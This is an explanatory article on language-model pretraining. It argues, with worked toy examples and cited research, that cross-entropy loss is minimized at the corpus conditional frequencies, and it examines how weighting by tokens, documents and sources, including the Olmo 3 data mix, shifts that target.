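# Maximum-likelihood training and the corpus conditional distribution as a language model's target

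## Background: corpora, contexts and next-token probabilities

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers build one by adjusting a large neural network until it predicts the text of a corpus, a collection of documents that now runs to trillions of words. In this first and longest part of training, the network's only task is to predict what people wrote. The finished model can therefore resemble a survey, giving each answer to a question about as often as people wrote it. How closely it does so depends on what the training rewards and on how a network of limited size handles text that is rare or contradictory.

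### What a language model computes

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while other languages are split into smaller pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show that the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. A token's context is all the text before it. For current models, the context can be hundreds of thousands of words long.

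Given a context, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. In the textbook's running example, the context is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is simplified to four tokens. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of which have probabilities close to zero in any given context.

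Most answers are longer than one token, and the chain rule of probability covers these. For a context c and a continuation made of tokens w₁ to wₙ,

P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

The probability of a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities, with each token added to the context before the next is predicted. If "all" has probability 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all" is added, then "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This rule is exact, and when the context starts empty, it gives the probability of a whole document, provided the vocabulary includes a token that marks the end. (Without that token, as Jurafsky and Martin note in the 2025 draft of their book, the probabilities would sum to one separately for each length of text.) A model of the next token is therefore also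 a model of entire texts. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, mention one pathological exception, in which some probability goes to strings that never end, and they cite a proof that common models avoid it.

A program can generate text by drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the context, and repeating. This is called sampling at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before each draw, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged. The model therefore gives each answer at a rate equal to its probability. In the example, "all" would come up about 44 times in a hundred.

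### Pretraining, base models and assistants

Pretraining resembles a guessing game that Claude Shannon used around 1950 to study how predictable English is. A player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and learns the right piece after every miss. In pretraining, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the network goes through a stretch of corpus text and at each position computes next-token probabilities from the actual preceding tokens, never from its own earlier guesses. The loss at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if the network gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08, the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82, when the passage continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, about 2.53, when it continues with "that". The average over positions is the cross-entropy loss. Gradient descent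 shifts every parameter, or adjustable number in the network, slightly in the direction that lowers this average, and the process repeats with the next stretch of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

By the chain rule, the logarithm of a text's probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Lowering the average loss on a corpus therefore raises the probability the model assigns to it, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. A short proof shows that the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. The idea of a poll rests mainly on this result.

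Nobody labels the corpus for truth in this procedure. The right answer at each position is whatever the author typed, so it matters who the authors were. Developers of closed models disclose little about their data, but Jurafsky and Martin report that open models train mainly on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of snapshots of the web, supplemented by more carefully chosen material such as Wikipedia and books. Developers remove duplicates, boilerplate and text that a classifier flags as toxic. The people who wrote the remaining text come disproportionately from the United States and other rich countries.

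Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. It can answer questions to some extent, because corpora contain many questions followed by answers. Given "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and the label "A:", a good base model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". The framing of the question matters a good deal. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, observes that a bare question run together with its answer may be an unlikely piece of text, whereas plays and film scripts are full of named speakers who ask and reply. Developers can use this by placing the user's question in the opening of a scripted conversation with a knowledgeable assistant.

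Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The first stage, instruction tuning, keeps the cross-entropy loss but applies it to a corpus of requests and good responses. Developers then train the model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and on problems in mathematics or logic where a program can check the result. None of these stages trains the model to match frequencies in web text. Wagner and Abend therefore describe pretraining as estimating a distribution, and use of the finished assistant as predicting a single good response. Measurement is needed to determine how much post-training changes a model's probabilities.

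### The claim that an answer is a poll

The claim at issue is that a language model's answer is a poll of its corpus, weighted by frequency. On this view, the model gives each continuation a probability equal to how often it follows the context in the corpus, as a share of all the context's occurrences.

An n-gram model, an older kind of language model, takes its next-word probabilities from corpus counts by construction, using only the last few words as context. Jurafsky and Martin compute one from 9,332 queries to the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a defunct dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley, California. The word "want" occurs 927 times in those queries. "Chinese" follows it six times, which gives a probability of 0.0065, while "english" has a probability of 0.0011. Jurafsky and Martin note that this difference may be cultural rather than linguistic, since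 more people were looking for Chinese food than for English food. The probabilities are therefore a crude poll of Berkeley diners. A neural network stores no table of counts, so the claim that its probabilities also reflect corpus frequencies needs an argument.

Suppose that the words "The capital of Australia is" occur ten times in a toy corpus, followed seven times by "Canberra" and three times by "Sydney", and that each city's name is one token. If the poll claim holds, a model trained on this corpus gives Canberra, the right answer, a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.3, and every other token zero. If we sampled its answer a thousand times at temperature 1, we would get "Canberra" about 700 times and "Sydney" about 300 times. The model would reproduce the proportions in the corpus rather than always give the majority answer.

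Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, has given the best-known statement of the idea. He argues that someone who prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, in an important sense, asking which words are most likely to come next given "the statistical distribution of words in the vast public corpus", rather than who walked on the Moon. He illustrates the implications for disputed matters with an invented politician, Boris Frump, who is revered and reviled in equal measure. A base model prompted with "Boris Frump is a" might produce a compliment or an obscenity with equal probability. Shanahan does not think the answer is what an average person would say, because an enormous population produced the text, which carries expertise that no one member has. In his more careful formulation, the question is about the model's own model of the statistics of language. Those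 statistics need not match the corpus's, and whether the poll claim holds depends on how close they are.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2025) writes in *Consensus machines* that language models are "at their core consensus machines" that pick from a distribution of possible answers learned from digitized human writing. He adds that this consensus is not a vote of experts, and that post-training and documents retrieved from the web also shape the distribution. His popular version is looser than the poll claim and probably closer to what most people have in mind.

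Social scientists have built methods on this idea. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". They treated each model's probability of answering "yes" at temperature 1 as the share of an imaginary population that would agree. They assume that a model is more likely to accept a statement the more often people endorse it in the training data, but concede that this is not established theoretically. They scored each statement on how widely a population agreed with it and how well its members predicted that agreement. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with those of 2,046 human respondents, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the respondents. These results are weak evidence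 for or against the poll claim, because the respondents were recruited from an online marketplace for small jobs, nobody counted how often the statements or their denials occur in any corpus, and many of the models had been through post-training.

A much-quoted remark by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, resembles the poll claim but concerns post-training. In November 2024 he advised people to think of asking an AI as "asking the average data labeler" on the internet. Companies pay data labelers to write or rate model responses. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means* relays his example that a model asked for the top ten sights in Amsterdam imitates how labelers answered similar requests. Karpathy also said that, instead of asking a model how to run a government, one might as well pay "Mary from Ohio" ten dollars to research the question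 for half an hour under the company's instructions. If this is a poll, it is of a small group of paid, heavily instructed labelers, with physicians and mathematicians brought in for specialist questions, and it does not measure how often sentences appear on the web.

### What depends on the claim

Someone who asks a model a question usually sees one answer. If the poll claim is right, that answer is a single ballot drawn from the box, and its fluency doesn't show how the other ballots were cast. In the toy corpus, "Sydney" appears in the same confident sentence as "Canberra". Asking many times would reveal the seven-to-three split, but the person asking would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

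When many people have checked a matter for themselves, the most common answer is usually right. Hausfather is hopeful for this reason, and he finds that one has to try quite hard to get a model to cast doubt on climate science. But he also says that rare or newly emerging answers start with a low probability, which makes a model less likely to give a recent correction to a long-standing error. Models also pick up associations from habits of writing. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model trained on many repetitions of "The professor said that he" comes to associate professors with men.

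Counting continuations does not distinguish between facts about the world, facts about fiction and facts about wording. Shanahan gives an example of each. The likely continuation of the Moon prompt is "Neil Armstrong", which is a fact about the world. "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" is likely to be followed by "the Shire", which is a fact about a novel. "Twinkle twinkle" is likely to be followed by "little star", which is only a fact about which words occur in a rhyme.

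Readers of a book or a web page can also check who wrote it, who published it and what it cites. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) treats a model's output as testimony distilled from earlier sources and points out that it comes without this information. The philosophical paper *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training preserves the statistical features of human testimony more reliably than it preserves who said a thing, where it came from, or what later undercut it. This is a prediction rather than a measured result, but it fits the training procedure, which scores a model only on how well it predicts the next token.

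Being wrong about the claim can also lead to mistakes. Suppose a model trained on the toy corpus gave Canberra 0.99. A reader who dismissed its answer as merely what the internet says would be discarding a better source than the corpus. A researcher who took 0.99 as the share of writers who favour Canberra would overestimate that share by 29 percentage points.

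## Why the loss is lowest at the corpus frequencies

Grouping the positions in the corpus by context lets us write the average cross-entropy loss as the sum of two terms. The first depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The second is zero when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest at those frequencies.

### Sorting the corpus by context

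Suppose the corpus has N positions. At position i the context is cᵢ, the next token is wᵢ, and the model gives that token the probability q(wᵢ | cᵢ). The loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln q(wᵢ | cᵢ).

The model's probabilities depend only on the context, so positions that share a context and a next token all have the same loss and can go into one pile. Let n(c) be the number of positions with context c, and n(c, w) the number of those where w comes next. Context c then makes up a share π(c) = n(c)/N of the corpus, and token w follows it in a share p(w | c) = n(c, w)/n(c) of its occurrences. These shares p(w | c) are the corpus conditional distribution. In this notation,

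L = Σ_c π(c) × [ −Σ_w p(w | c) ln q(w | c) ].

Adding and subtracting ln p(w | c) inside the bracket splits it in two:

−Σ_w p(w | c) ln q(w | c) = −Σ_w p(w | c) ln p(w | c) + Σ_w p(w | c) ln [ p(w | c) / q(w | c) ].

The sum that contains only p is the entropy of the corpus conditional distribution, H(c). It measures how much the continuations of c vary in the corpus. It is zero if the same token always comes next. The sum that contains both p and q is the KL divergence from the corpus to the model, KL(c), which is the extra loss from predicting with q when the tokens follow p. The whole loss is therefore

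L = Σ_c π(c) × [ H(c) + KL(c) ].

It remains to show that KL(c) is never negative, a result known as Gibbs' inequality. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, because the straight line x − 1 touches the curve ln x there and lies above it everywhere else. Take x = q/p for each token that follows c at least once in the corpus, and sum over those tokens:

−KL(c) = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − 1 ≤ 0.

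The last step holds because the model's probabilities for these tokens sum to at most one. For KL(c) to be zero, q must equal p for every token that follows c, which leaves no probability for any other token.

If a model's probabilities can vary independently across contexts, every KL(c) can be zero at once. The loss then equals Σ π(c)H(c), its minimum, which it reaches only when the model's probabilities match the corpus frequencies in every context that occurs. The shares π(c) affect how much a mismatch raises the loss, but not which probabilities minimize it. A context that never occurs in the corpus has no term in the sum, so the loss doesn't constrain the model's probabilities there.

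Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, call this a well-known property of cross-entropy. They state it for the "true" distribution of text, whereas the derivation above uses counts. The algebra is the same, but the average loss over a finite corpus is lowest at the frequencies of that corpus, which may be a poor estimate of the population distribution when counts are small. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) infers further that a model's probabilities "reflect the empirical frequencies in the training data". This is true of a model at the minimum, but the algebra doesn't show that a trained network reaches it.

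### The toy corpus

In the toy corpus, "Canberra" follows "The capital of Australia is" seven times and "Sydney" follows it three times. We assume the phrase opens a document each time, so the whole context is identical. The table gives the loss for four possible models in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Probability of Canberra / Sydney | Entropy | KL divergence | Loss | Probability of all ten continuations |
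|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.693 | 0.00098 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.00222 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.765 | 0.00048 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.611 | 0.778 | 1.389 | 0.0000009 |

The last column gives the product of the ten probabilities, which is highest in the row with the lowest loss because minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the likelihood. The model in the bottom row names the right capital 99 times in a hundred, yet its loss is more than twice that of a model that names the wrong one three times in ten. Each "Sydney" in the corpus adds −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, to its total loss, and its near-certainty about "Canberra" reduces the loss by far too little to make up for that. Raising the probability of "Canberra" lowers the loss only until it matches the frequency of "Canberra" in the corpus.

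Gradient descent arrives at the same place. For each token w in the vocabulary, a network computes a raw score z(w), called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

q(w | c) = exp z(w) / Σ_v exp z(v).

At a single position, the derivative of the loss with respect to z(w) is q(w | c) − 1 if w came next and q(w | c) if it did not. Averaged over all occurrences of the context, this is

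q(w | c) − p(w | c),

the model's probability minus the corpus share. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so it raises tokens that the model underrates relative to the corpus and lowers those it overrates. At 50/50, the derivative for "Canberra" is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and its logit goes up. At 90/10 the derivative is +0.2, and the logit comes down.

At 70/30 the average derivative is zero. Each "Canberra" in the corpus still contributes −0.3 and each "Sydney" +0.7, but there are seven Canberras for every three Sydneys, so the contributions cancel. For a single context the loss is a convex function of the logits, so it has no local minimum higher than the global one.

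### From tokens to whole answers

Frequency matching carries over from single tokens to longer answers. Suppose that, of the seven documents with "Canberra", five continue with a full stop and two with a comma. At the minimum loss, the model gives "Canberra" followed by a comma a probability of 7/10 × 2/7 = 2/10, which is the share of the ten documents that continue this way. The sevens cancel, and the same happens at each later step, because each fraction's numerator is the next one's denominator. A string of any length therefore gets a probability equal to the share of the context's occurrences that it follows. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, state more generally that if a model matches every next-token distribution, the product of its probabilities matches the distribution of whole sequences.

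Starting from an empty context, a model at the minimum could generate only documents that are already in the corpus, each as often as it occurs there. Such a model would not be useful, which suggests that real models are useful because they don't match the corpus frequencies exactly.

### What the logarithm contributes

Whether a loss is lowest only at the corpus frequencies depends on a property that statisticians identified while studying how to grade weather forecasters. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each combination of a probability forecast and an outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Glenn Brier looked in 1950 for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The property he wanted is now called strict propriety. A rule is strictly proper if the average penalty is lowest only when the forecast equals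 the actual distribution of outcomes.

Gibbs' inequality shows that minus the logarithm is a strictly proper scoring rule. For forecasts made from a context, Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that a rule is strictly proper if and only if the average penalty is lowest exactly when the forecast for each context is the conditional distribution of outcomes given that context (leaving aside contexts with probability zero). It follows that a loss that is not strictly proper will fail to produce frequency matching on at least some data.

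Three alternatives, all of which Gneiting and Raftery (2005) analyse in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how much depends on this choice:

- **Squared error.** Brier's own rule adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, counting the token that came next as 1 and all others as 0. In the toy corpus the average penalty is 0.42 at 70/30 and 0.50 at both 50/50 and 90/10. This rule is strictly proper, and a model trained on it would also aim for the corpus frequencies.
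- **Top guess only.** Suppose the model earns a point when its most probable token comes next, and nothing otherwise. Any model that puts "Canberra" first earns 0.7 on average, whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99. Its top guess is the majority answer every time, and the probabilities behind that guess can be almost anything. The rule is proper but not strictly so: 70/30 does as well as any forecast, but so do countless others.
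- **The plain probability.** Suppose the model earns the probability it gave to the token that came next, without the logarithm. This equals its average score if it sampled an answer and got a point for each match. It earns 0.58 at 70/30 and 0.70 with everything on "Canberra". The best model gives the majority answer with certainty, so the rule is not proper at all.

Without the logarithm, the loss would be lowest when the model put all its probability on the most frequent continuation, rather than matching the corpus frequencies. This matters for assistants because some post-training rewards sampled responses instead of scoring probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) derives conditions under which a language model should be calibrated, but the derivation requires cross-entropy loss. It therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning,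 though it does not rule it out.

Squared error would also work for matching frequencies. One reason developers use the logarithm instead is that the logarithmic rule is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that, with more than two possible outcomes, it is the only strictly proper rule of this kind, up to a linear transformation. Locality is useful for whole texts because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, which makes it infeasible to add up squared errors over all of them.

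Shao and colleagues got around the problem by applying other rules one token at a time, where the sum runs only over the vocabulary. They trained translation and summarization models with squared error and with the spherical rule, which divides the probability of the actual token by the length of the whole probability vector. They also used both rules to instruction-tune two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They report that changing the loss alone could improve the output substantially. All these losses are lowest at the same distribution, so the gains have to come from how the models behave away from it. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that strictly proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Shao and colleagues' experiments don't test frequency matching, because they measured the quality of translations and summaries generated by searching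 for high-probability outputs instead of by sampling.

The rules also differ in how heavily they penalize ignoring rare answers. Shao and colleagues consider 100 options, one with a probability of 0.901 and the others with 0.001 each. Higher scores are better. A forecast that gives the likeliest option a probability of 1 scores 0.802 under squared error, where the best possible score is 0.812. Under the spherical rule it scores 0.9010, and the best possible is 0.9011. Under the logarithmic rule it scores minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to options that sometimes occur. Training with squared error or the spherical rule would therefore give a network little incentive to keep a continuation that the corpus contains one time in a thousand, whereas the logarithmic rule would penalize it infinitely for giving that continuation zero probability.

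### Whether a network can reach the minimum

The proof assumes that the model can assign any probabilities, including zero. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) asks when a network trained by gradient descent can do the same. He groups the training set as above, into m distinct contexts, each with its share of the data and its own next-token frequencies. Most of these frequencies are zero. For example, after "She is excellent at her role as a", a corpus may contain "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother", but not "run". The entropy Σ π(c)H(c) is then a lower bound on the loss.

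His model is simpler than a real network. Each context already has a fixed vector of d numbers, and training adjusts only the matrix W that converts these vectors into logits. Two conditions on the data are together enough for the loss to approach the bound:

- **Compatibility.** Some matrix must give the right ratios among the tokens that do occur, for all contexts at once. The difference between two tokens' logits has to equal the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. For Canberra and Sydney this is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85.
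- **Separability.** Some matrix must give equal logits to all the tokens that occur after a context, and put them at least one unit above every token that does not. Adding a large multiple γ of this matrix to the other leaves the ratios alone, while the probability of each absent token falls to at most a constant times e^(−γ).

As γ grows, the loss approaches the entropy but never reaches it, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the 49,998 tokens other than the two cities all have the same logit. Sydney's logit would have to exceed theirs by about 16.5 for their combined probability to fall to one in a thousand. Thrampoulidis proves that when both conditions hold, gradient descent drives the loss towards the bound while the weights grow without limit.

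Both conditions are sure to hold if d is larger than m and the context vectors are linearly independent. With a corpus of trillions of tokens, this would require vectors with an impractical number of dimensions. Thrampoulidis points out that nonlinear networks can gain the necessary parameters from width or depth instead, so the requirement is less impractical than it seems.

In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) tested this with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. For one dataset, they kept the most frequent five-word contexts from TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories. This left a vocabulary of 104 words and about 3,050 examples of some 400 distinct contexts. The entropy, which is the lowest possible loss, was 1.017 nats, about as much uncertainty as a choice among 2.8 equally likely words. A four-layer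 transformer reached a loss within about 0.0001 nats of this minimum, and its logits approached the log-ratios of the corpus frequencies. Its vectors had only 128 dimensions, far fewer than the number of contexts, but unlike Thrampoulidis's model, it could adjust them during training.

Gradient descent can train a network to match the corpus frequencies, at least when each context occurs about eight times on average and the network is large relative to its training data. Zhao and colleagues say that state-of-the-art language models do not reach this regime.

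### The premises

The derivation is undisputed, but Saunshi and colleagues say that nobody can hope to learn the optimal solution in practice because of limits of expressivity, optimization and statistics. Each limit corresponds to a premise of the proof.

Real networks don't satisfy the premise of an unrestricted model, one that can set its probabilities for each context without changing them for any other. Their expressivity is limited, and they compute all their logits from shared parameters. Saunshi and colleagues prove that when word vectors are fixed and have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, even the best model is only guaranteed to match a projection of the true distribution (see "What a model with limited capacity keeps and drops").

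The proof also assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss. In practice, developers stop when the budget runs out or further progress is not worth the cost. How close the model gets to the minimum has to be measured, using corpora whose frequencies are known (see "How closely trained models match known frequencies").

The toy corpus repeats its context ten times, but long contexts in real text rarely repeat. If a context occurs only once, its corpus conditional distribution gives the token that followed it a probability of one, so a model that matches the corpus frequencies predicts that token with certainty (see "Contexts that occur once, and how probabilities are smoothed").

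The loss sums over positions, so each occurrence counts equally. If developers show the network some documents more often than others, the loss is lowest at the frequencies weighted by how often each document is shown (see "What gets counted: occurrences, documents and source weights").

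## What gets counted: occurrences, documents and source weights

The cross-entropy loss has one term for each token of the corpus, so a document of 9,000 tokens supplies thirty times as many terms as one of 300. For any one context, though, a document counts once for each time the context occurs in it, regardless of the document's length. Developers also change the counts when they choose which documents to include and repeat.

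### Terms of the loss and counts on a question

Suppose a corpus has four documents, all of which open with "The capital of Australia is". One is 9,000 tokens long and continues with "Sydney". The other three are each 300 tokens long and continue with "Canberra". The long document supplies 9,000 of the 9,900 terms in the loss, or 91%, but only one of those terms scores the prediction after the opening phrase. Its other 8,999 terms concern other contexts. Each short document also has one term for the prediction after the opening phrase, so Canberra outnumbers Sydney three to one there, and the loss is lowest when the model gives Canberra a probability of 75%.

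The gradient of the total loss is the sum of the gradients of each token's loss, so a document of T tokens contributes T terms, which differ in size. The derivative of a token's loss with respect to the correct token's logit is −0.01 when the model assigns the correct token a probability of 0.99, and −0.9 when the probability is 0.1. A long document of predictable boilerplate therefore contributes many terms but changes the parameters very little.

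Developers could instead average the loss within each document and then average the results, so that all documents have equal weight. A token in the long document would then have a weight of 1/9,000, and a token in a short one 1/300. Each "Canberra" would count thirty times as much as the "Sydney", and Canberra's share would be

(3/300) / (3/300 + 1/9,000) = 98.9%.

Equal weights for documents make the vote on this question less equal, because a short document spreads its weight over fewer statements.

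Replacing counts with sums of weights in the previous section's derivation gives the general rule. If position i has weight uᵢ, the loss is lowest when q(w | c) equals the total weight of the positions where w follows c, divided by the total weight of all positions with context c. A weight that depends only on the context cancels because it appears in both totals, but one that depends on what comes later usually doesn't. *Length Value Model* (2026), a paper on models that predict length token by token, derives the corresponding result for regression, where weights that depend only on the current state leave the optimum unchanged but dividing by the sequence's final length can shift it. For example, a document's length can't be determined from the words "The capital of Australia is", so dividing by length favours whichever answer appears in shorter documents.

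### Between tokens and documents

Both kinds of averaging belong to one family, in which a document of n tokens has total weight n^α and each of its tokens has weight n^(α−1). All tokens count equally when α = 1, and all documents count equally when α = 0. The results for the four documents above are as follows.

| α | Long document's share of the total weight | Weight of each "Canberra" relative to "Sydney" | Probability of Canberra at the minimum |
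|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 1 | 75.0% |
| 1/2 | 64.6% | 5.5 | 94.3% |
| 0 | 25.0% | 30 | 98.9% |

Training usually gives every token the same weight, as Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) observe in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the standard method, which they used to pretrain a family of open models. They joined documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of 8,192 tokens. For the smaller of their two models, each training step averaged the loss over 512 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens. Every step has the same number of tokens, so every token has the same weight.

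With batches of varying size this no longer holds. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of speech models, shows that averaging within each batch gives a token more weight if its batch is small. (The weights are still not proportional to the changes in the parameters, because the AdamW optimizer rescales each step using past gradients.)

Cutting text into sequences also changes the contexts. The 9,000-token document would not fit into an 8,192-token sequence, so the network would predict its last part without seeing its beginning. All its terms would remain in the loss, but some would have different contexts from those in the original document.

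Several developers have recently chosen an α between 0 and 1, mostly for models that handle images as well as text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes replacing a per-sample loss with a per-token loss normalized by a square root, to balance text against multimodal data. *InternVL3.5* (2025) uses a similar "square averaging" in pretraining to avoid favouring longer or shorter responses. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) gives the n^α formula and uses α = 1 for the stages with shorter contexts, then α = 1/2 for the last 350 billion of 15.2 trillion tokens, when single samples could be up to 256,000 tokens long. With α = 1/2, a sample with sixteen times as many tokens as another has four times its weight.

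The Youtu team trained a model for 100 billion tokens with each of the two settings. The average score on text benchmarks stayed at 61.90, while the average on vision-language benchmarks rose from 61.81 to 62.54, mainly because of tasks that involve locating things in an image. Stable text scores are poor evidence that the probabilities stayed the same. In the table above, going from α = 1 to α = 1/2 raises the probability of Canberra from 75% to 94%, but a benchmark that scores only the top guess would show no change because Canberra is the top guess in both cases.

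Weights can also differ from token to token within a document. Helm and colleagues compared the probabilities that a long-context model and a short-context model gave to each actual next token, and gave more weight to tokens on which the two disagreed. One example is the name Melquíades in *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, when the character returns after an absence of 10,000 tokens. When they extended a Llama model's context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, one version of this scheme raised the model's average score on long-context tests from 67.1 to 68.5, but lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 63.4 to 60.2.

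These weights depend on the token that came next, so they don't cancel. If such a scheme gave each "Sydney" twice the weight of each "Canberra", the seven-to-three split in the earlier toy corpus would become seven to six. Helm and colleagues accept that uniform weights would be preferable with unlimited data, since the loss would then be lowest at the distribution that generated the text. They argue for other weights because real training data is finite.

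Reinforcement learning involves the same choice, although its target is not the corpus frequencies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two runs that differed only in the line of code that averages the loss. Answers became more concise in one run and more rambling in the other. *DAPO* (2025) reports that averaging within each response first barely penalized gibberish in very long responses, so responses grew longer. It counts tokens equally instead.

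### Where length matters

A long document can make the same claim several times. If the 9,000-token article named Sydney as the capital ten times, Sydney would have ten mentions to Canberra's three. The ten mentions have different contexts, since each follows a different stretch of the article, but a network that treats similar contexts alike will still pool them to some extent.

Habits of style and stance appear at many positions. An author who writes "colour" does so throughout. A 9,000-token polemic against a politician contains many places where an unflattering word comes next, while a 300-token reply in the politician's defence contains only a few where a favourable word does. Each occurrence counts once, so the polemic counts for far more than the reply. A base model asked to describe the politician would lean towards the side that wrote more, even if equally many people wrote on each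 side.

Document length also matters when a network can't fit everything, because the network reduces its loss most by being accurate where the loss has many terms, and long documents supply most of those terms. A model may learn almost nothing from a source whose mixture weight (its share of the training tokens) is below some threshold (see "What a model with limited capacity keeps and drops").

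### Tokenizers and languages

The tokenizer determines how many terms a sentence adds to the loss. Suppose a sentence takes 10 tokens in English and 20 in another language, which is plausible given that Jurafsky and Martin's 12-word German title came to 27 tokens. If a corpus has equally many sentences in both languages, the other language supplies two thirds of the terms. If developers instead allot the same number of tokens to each, the other language has half as many sentences as English, so a given claim has fewer chances to appear in that language.

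The number of tokens in a city's name does not change the count for a question, because frequency matching holds for whole strings. A question and its translation are different contexts, so the literal target has a separate count for each, and adding German pages about Canberra would not change the target's English answer. Real networks use the same parameters for all languages and need not keep the counts separate.

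The balance between languages is barely an issue for the web pages in Olmo 3's corpus, because Ettinger and colleagues kept only pages that a classifier recognized as containing English. This step removed 6.2 billion documents that had passed earlier filters, so the text in them isn't counted.

### The Olmo 3 mix

Ettinger and colleagues published their training data along with their models, so outsiders can see how they weighted it. They assembled a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens of cleaned text and drew a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from it. The table is derived from their token and document counts.

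| Source | Share of documents in the mix | Share of tokens in the mix | Average tokens per document | Tokens in the mix for each token in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 81.4% | 76.1% | 1,430 | 0.55 |
| Science PDFs | 2.2% | 13.6% | 9,610 | 0.83 |
| Code | 13.6% | 6.9% | 780 | 3.0 |
| Math web pages | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1,590 | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5,580 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.1% | 0.04% | 590 | 0.68 |

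(The document counts appear to include repeats, although a footnote describes the documents as unique: the mix has 526 million code files and the pool only 167 million.)

The choice between counting tokens and counting documents matters most for PDFs and code. There are six times as many code files as PDFs, but the average PDF is about twelve times as long as the average code file. PDFs therefore supply twice as much of the loss as code does, but code would have six times the weight of PDFs if every document counted equally.

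The collection the team gathered for later training on longer contexts is even more lopsided. About 12,200 of its PDFs are over a million tokens long. They make up roughly one in 1,800 of its documents but 4.2% of its tokens. The team ultimately used no documents from this collection longer than about 64,000 tokens.

The last column of the table shows how mixing changes the target. If the network sees each token from source s an average of r_s times, the loss is lowest at

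Σ_s r_s n_s(c, w) / Σ_s r_s n_s(c),

where n_s counts occurrences within that source. For an invented example, suppose that "The smallest natural number is" continues with "1" on 100 ordinary web pages in the pool and with "0" on 20 math pages. In the pool, "0" has a share of 17%. In the mix, the web pages count about 55 times and the math pages about 89 times, assuming that these pages are typical of their sources, and the share of "0" rises to 62%. Nobody has changed their mind about the natural numbers, but the majority answer is different.

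A researcher who wants to compare a model's answers with its corpus therefore has to count in the mixed data used for training. The web page for Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* has a prominent notice that the pool predates the mixing, and it directs anyone interested in the actual training data to the mix.

Ettinger and colleagues weighted their sources to make models do well on tests, not to make the corpus resemble a population, as pollsters do when they weight respondents. They trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixes of sources and measured how well each predicted the answers to test questions. They used the results to estimate how other mixes would perform and searched for the best one, limiting any source to roughly four to seven repetitions. The chosen mix gave much more weight to web pages about science, mathematics and software, and favoured Python over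 Java. When the team optimized for question answering, mathematics or code alone, it got a different mix each time. Its models did slightly worse on general knowledge tests than its previous ones, which the team attributes to the emphasis on science and technology.

### Filters, copies and repetition

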